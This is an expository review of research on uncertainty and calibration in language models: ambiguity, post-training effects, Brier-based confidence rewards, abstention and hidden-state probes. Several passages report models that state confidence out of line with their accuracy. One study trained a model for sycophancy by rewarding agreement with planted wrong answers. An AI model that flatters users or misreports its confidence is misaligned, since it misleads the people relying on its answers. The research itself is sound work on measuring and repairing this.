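Language models face this problem whenever a question has several good answers. If asked what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, a model might answer "anagram" in half its samples and "dyslexia" in the other half. The disagreement looks like ignorance, but each answer fits a reading of the question. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty scores track errors well on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. They cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on agreement between samples or between models are guaranteed to correlate with ignorance only when there is no ambiguity.

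The first experiment tested whether any signals could detect ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, where people labeled which questions have several answers, six uncertainty scores from Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55. Probes on the model's hidden states reached 0.71 at the last layer and 0.73 at a middle layer, so the states contained information about ambiguity that the scores lacked. Some of that information may be in the wording of the question, where a text classifier could also find it. On TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the labels, the probes scored only 0.54 and 0.56, no better than the uncertainty scores.

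The researchers then trained an error predictor with separate parts for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. They measured how well it chose which answers to reject, on a scale where rejecting answers in a random order scores 0 and in a perfect order scores 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B when the predictor had no information about ambiguity, an estimate of it, or the dataset's labels for it.

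| Uncertainty score | AmbigQA, none | AmbigQA, estimate | AmbigQA, labels | TriviaQA, none | TriviaQA, estimate | TriviaQA, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Mutual information | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread across groups of answers with the same meaning. Separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions helped semantic entropy considerably, but this separation added little once the predictor had all six scores.

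Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the estimate often beats the labels because it is graded, while a label is only yes or no. But with mutual information on TriviaQA, the labels didn't help at all, while the estimate nearly tripled the score. The estimate therefore probably carries other information about errors, and not all of the gain comes from separating ambiguity from ignorance. The researchers also tuned their predictors on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they report results for, which could account for some of the smaller gains.

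Mutual information was the weakest of the six scores on both datasets, even though it applies the idea of the two coins to a language model. It puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt and measures how far its successive answers depart from independence. A likely reason for the poor result is that nobody had trained the model on independent pairs of answers, so it may repeat an answer from its prompt, or avoid repeating it, for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

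The source of ambiguity also affects how much it disrupts uncertainty scores. *MAQA* (2024) compared the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with questions that ask for several answers, such as "Which countries border Austria?" Scores became much worse at detecting errors on the multi-answer questions than on the ambiguous ones. Most ambiguous questions still seem to have one answer, and a model that settles on one interpretation gives consistent answers when sampled repeatedly.

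### Disagreement between people

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can combine two kinds of ambiguity. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, consider how viewers feel about Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. A model may correctly predict that half will choose "contentment" and half "sadness". Half the viewers may see a peaceful night while the others think of a distant home, or every viewer may be torn. If the viewers are divided, it helps to ask how a particular viewer sees the painting.

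Pooling the viewers loses I(Y;B), the information that a viewer's belief B gives about their choice Y. This loss is 0.53 bits per viewer if each group picks its favoured emotion 90% of the time, and zero if everyone is torn. Standard training scores each prediction against a single person's choice, so it can't distinguish these populations, just as it can't distinguish the coins.

Li and colleagues trained models to list the beliefs that people might hold, estimate how common each is, and predict the choices of those who hold it. Training uses Bayes' rule to divide the credit for each observed choice among the beliefs. In the example with 90%, an answer of "sadness" counts 90% towards the belief about home and 10% towards the peaceful night. On a set of opinion surveys, predictions from the larger of two models had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.024 from each demographic group's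 answers, compared with 0.043 for the best alternative. Its prediction for the whole population also improved, from 0.035 to 0.020. On artificial images where the annotators followed known rules, the method recovered the groups better than methods trained with group labels.

It can do this because the training data usually include some information about each person, such as a demographic group. The method assumes that a person's group and choice are independent once their belief is known, so the group serves as a second observation of that belief. If several lists of beliefs fit the data equally well, the method favors the shorter list, and any remaining choice depends on the language model's prior.

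The result still concerns ambiguity. Even a model with complete information about the population would encounter both disagreement among viewers and mixed feelings within a single viewer, and neither shows how little the model has learned about a painting.

### The objective and the representation

The training objective causes the failure to separate the two coins. Even if z identified the input completely, a loss that scores one outcome at a time would not train the network to estimate its own ignorance accurately. Training on pairs of outcomes corrected SNGP's estimates without changing its basic design or its accuracy.

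A better objective can't restore a distinction that the representation has lost. In the earlier example with three inputs, suppose the network merges the rare input B, where y = 1 has a probability of 0.9, with the common input C, where the probability is 0.2. The best prediction for the merged vector is 0.214. A calibrated pair predictor would report an average squared gap of 0.0096, or a typical error of about 0.1. That is correct for the two inputs together, but the prediction is off by 0.69 for B, which makes up one in fifty of the merged cases. If the network merges B with A instead, the reported gap is zero, which is correct for the probabilities but doesn't reflect how few examples of B the network has seen.

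The problem is worse for inputs from outside the training data. If feature collapse gives a fox the same features as a dog, the fox gets the dog's value of V, however well the network has learned to predict pairs. It also gets the dog's feature density, so the separate density signal in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty doesn't help.

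## Whether post-training erases the information or only distorts the report

After next-token training, companies usually post-train a language model before releasing it, using example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for correct solutions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented that this could harm calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training worsens their calibration even when it raises their accuracy.

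It is hard to tell how today's models compare, because developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, though each listed dozens of benchmark results. The outside tests from late 2026 are narrow, and the models did poorly on them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged writers' ages and stated their confidence. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. In Kim and Moon's visual tests, GPT-6 Luna's stated predictions also missed its particular weaknesses.

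Post-training doesn't always do damage. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. Despite the title, the expected calibration error of its answer probabilities rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which is within the noise. (This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.)

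Where calibration gets worse, post-training may have removed information about likely errors from the hidden states, or it may have left the information there and changed how the model turns it into probabilities and words. In the second case, it should be possible to repair the model's reported confidence without teaching it anything new about its errors.

### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing a hard exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess.

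Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks score answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining earns zero. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. At 60%, guessing loses 0.6 points, so the model scores better by abstaining.

This explains why a model that can recognize its doubtful answers would give them anyway. It doesn't show that the model can recognize them.

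### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Reinforcement learning for mathematics or code often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence q, that number does not affect the reward. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6 whether q is 10% or 100%.

The reward pushes the probabilities that the model gives its answers towards certainty. Suppose on some group of questions answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model that samples them in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average. If it always answers A, it earns 0.6. Log loss would penalize that shift, which is why the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration for base models but not after reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B for correctness alone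 raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out to 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

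| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness alone | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The Brier term wouldn't work by itself. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported at 60% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.24. If the reward also includes 1 point for a correct answer, the 60% answer averages 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 and the wrong answer still gets 0. Log loss can't replace the Brier term, because with natural logarithms the 60% answer would average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the wrong answer's 0.

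### How quickly calibration recovers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. The table gives averages for those six.

| Training and signal | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other calibration error |
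|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| With Brier term, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

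After training for correctness alone, the calibration error on HotpotQA equals the error rate, 37%, as it would if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration error was even larger before training, and it fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's overly high confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

The base model's stated confidence was already almost useless, so the training in this experiment had no good verbal report to spoil. When researchers call base models calibrated, they are usually referring to the probabilities or consistency of the models' answers rather than to stated confidence.

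Adding the Brier term to the reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on the other datasets, where the calibration error remained large, at 0.21. The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained for correctness alone still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when given that instruction, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of only 0.09 without it.

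Guo, Gu and colleagues reported a similar repair in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026). Their reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same formula written differently. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 0.345 to 0.358.

A model that always gave 36% confidence would also have had a calibration error close to zero, but its Brier score would have been 0.23. The trained model's was 0.166, so its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. Across five sets of factual questions, rescaling the original confidences left 53 to 69% of wrong answers with a confidence above one half, compared with 3% after training with the reward.

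Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, kept a model's answers fixed and trained only its confidence in them. On factual questions, training with a Brier reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.16 and raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.83. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the model got better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with the AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.67, but the calibration error stayed at about a third.

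Another reward gave better calibration. Jenane and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, measured how much their meanings varied, and converted that spread into a probability of error for the model to predict. Calibration error fell to 0.07 on the factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics, while the AUROCs barely changed. The spread is a property of the model before this training, so the training taught the model to report something it already had. Like other measures of answer consistency, the spread would miss an error that the model repeats across samples, such as "Sydney".

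Asking the original model to reason before stating its uncertainty raised the AUROC on factual questions from 0.52 to 0.66, so at least part of the information was available without further training.

### From internal state to stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model, arrives at the confidence it states. The model read a trivia question and its own short answer, then had to rate its confidence. It might have worked out the rating only on reaching the request, but the experiments point to an earlier computation:

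1. At the line break just after the answer, the model collects information from the answer's tokens. In one version of the experiment, this happened mainly in layers 22 to 28.
2. At the last token before the rating, it retrieves that information from the line break, mainly in layers 30 to 36.
3. The remaining layers turn it into a number or a phrase.

In one test, the researchers took the model's internal state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it after a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. In another test, they blocked the last token from attending to the line break, which changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

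The confidence rating reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the rating, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the rating predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

A model's hidden state can also predict whether its answer is right much better than its stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, using the hidden state just before each answer. On a different set of factual questions, the probe had a calibration error of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.53 and 0.81 for the model's stated confidence. The calibration comparison favors the probe because it was trained on answers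 marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence was not fitted to those marks. The difference in AUROC is better evidence that the model's states contained information that its stated confidence left out.

### Knowing and abstaining

To abstain well, a model needs an estimate of its chance of being right and a rule for how low that chance must be before it declines to answer. Training can change the rule without changing the estimate.

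In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Before training, the model got about 70% of the problems right. As long as 70% of the reward for a correct answer exceeded the reward for "I don't know", the model didn't collapse into abstaining. When the reward for "I don't know" was high enough, the model answered at most a fifth of the problems, though it presumably still knew how to solve the others it had gotten right before training.

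In Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. During training, the model always received some reward for answering "derivable", but received reward for "underivable" only if it gave a valid justification. Under some reward schemes, the trained model called at least 80% of the underivable conclusions derivable. They fitted a linear probe before this training and applied it unchanged to ten such models. The probe still separated derivable from underivable conclusions, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

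However, the probe's scores for the underivable conclusions had shifted, so with its original cutoff it now classified 55 to 98% of them as derivable, much as the models did. The training had therefore changed the models' internal states as well as their words, while mostly preserving the probe's ranking of the conclusions. But the probe measured whether a conclusion was derivable, not how likely the model was to be wrong.

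Bottman and Oblomkov cite a result by Shi and colleagues that is closer to self-evaluation. Fine-tuning on examples damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes, even those fitted on the base model, could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Such probes may be detecting only features of the question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that wording alone is enough to separate some sets of unanswerable questions from answerable ones, although probes did much better than a text classifier on mathematics and reading questions.

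Truth and refusal also seem to have separate directions in the hidden states. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was nearly the same in base and post-trained models, while the direction for refusal differed and transferred poorly from one to the other. This fits the idea that post-training changes how a model uses its information more than the information itself, although refusing a request is not the same as admitting ignorance.

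### Did calibration training find the signal or create it?

The quick repairs to calibration suggest that the information survived post-training. If a model can become calibrated while its accuracy barely changes, it probably isn't learning much about the subject. But it could still be learning to detect its own errors, and its repaired confidence would look the same as if the information had survived.

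Guo and colleagues argue that their training sharpened an existing signal. They found that the overall geometry of the hidden states hardly changed, and that the model's predictions changed mainly at the digit where it states its confidence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a new signal along one direction among thousands could also leave the overall geometry almost unchanged.

The probe of the original model is more convincing. About 73% of that model's answers were wrong. The probe caught 86% of these errors, and 89% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A classifier that used surface features of the response did little better than flagging every answer, since only 75% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The hidden states therefore contained usable information about errors before training with the new reward.

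In both the HotpotQA and the mathematics experiments, one simple signal from the model trained for correctness ranked its errors about as well as the Brier-trained model's stated confidence did. On HotpotQA, that signal was the answer probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.69 for the stated confidence. A linear probe on the same model's last layer reached only 0.55, so it missed information that the model still held. On mathematics, the probe did better (0.65) and the answer probabilities worse (0.52), while the stated confidence scored 0.67. On datasets outside the training subject, the stated confidence was ahead both times, at 0.68 against 0.60 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 against 0.53 after training on mathematics. There the Brier training may have added something, perhaps by teaching the model to reason about its uncertainty in writing.

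Comparing probes before and after post-training could settle whether post-training erases the information or only distorts the report. Researchers would show both versions of the model the same questions and the same answers. They would fit a probe on the earlier model's representations to predict whether each answer is correct, apply it unchanged to the later model, and then fit a new probe on the later model. The answers have to stay the same because post-training changes which questions a model gets right, so the probes would otherwise have different targets.

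- If the old probe still works, the information has survived in much the same form.
- If only the fresh probe works on the later model, the information is still readable but has moved.
- If the old probe worked before post-training and neither works afterwards, post-training has made the information unreadable to probes of this kind.
- If no probe works before and a fresh one works afterwards, training has created the signal or made it readable for the first time.

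The fresh probe is necessary because training can rotate a direction without removing what it encodes. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction by about 64 degrees on average. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), the direction for harmful requests rotated by only 17 to 35 degrees, and the old probes worked about as well as before.

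No one appears to have made the full comparison for a language model's knowledge of its own errors. The closest study is of a model that draws, inspects and repairs images. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replayed the same 553 series of images through the base model, a fine-tuned version and a version trained with rewards. A linear probe for whether an image was correct had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 in all three. Training with rewards had made the model better at repairing its images, but the information about mistakes that the probe could read stayed about the same.

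Post-training can improve a model's report as well as distort it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judgements about a given text. Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training taught them to. When the models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor and post-training made them worse on average. These results may not apply to a model's judgement of its own answer, since nothing in the question states whether the answer is right.

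The clearest sign of a real loss comes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), which tested whether probes could read which item a prompt had paired with which name. When a model was trained on a reward for code, the accuracy of a probe fitted before that training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes fitted afresh reached only 0.792, so rotation of the representations may explain some of the decline but probably not all of it. In another model, fine-tuning on examples raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. If information about errors behaves in the same way, some kinds of post-training will make it harder to read and others easier, and we won't be able to tell which has happened just from seeing that the model's report is bad or has been repaired.
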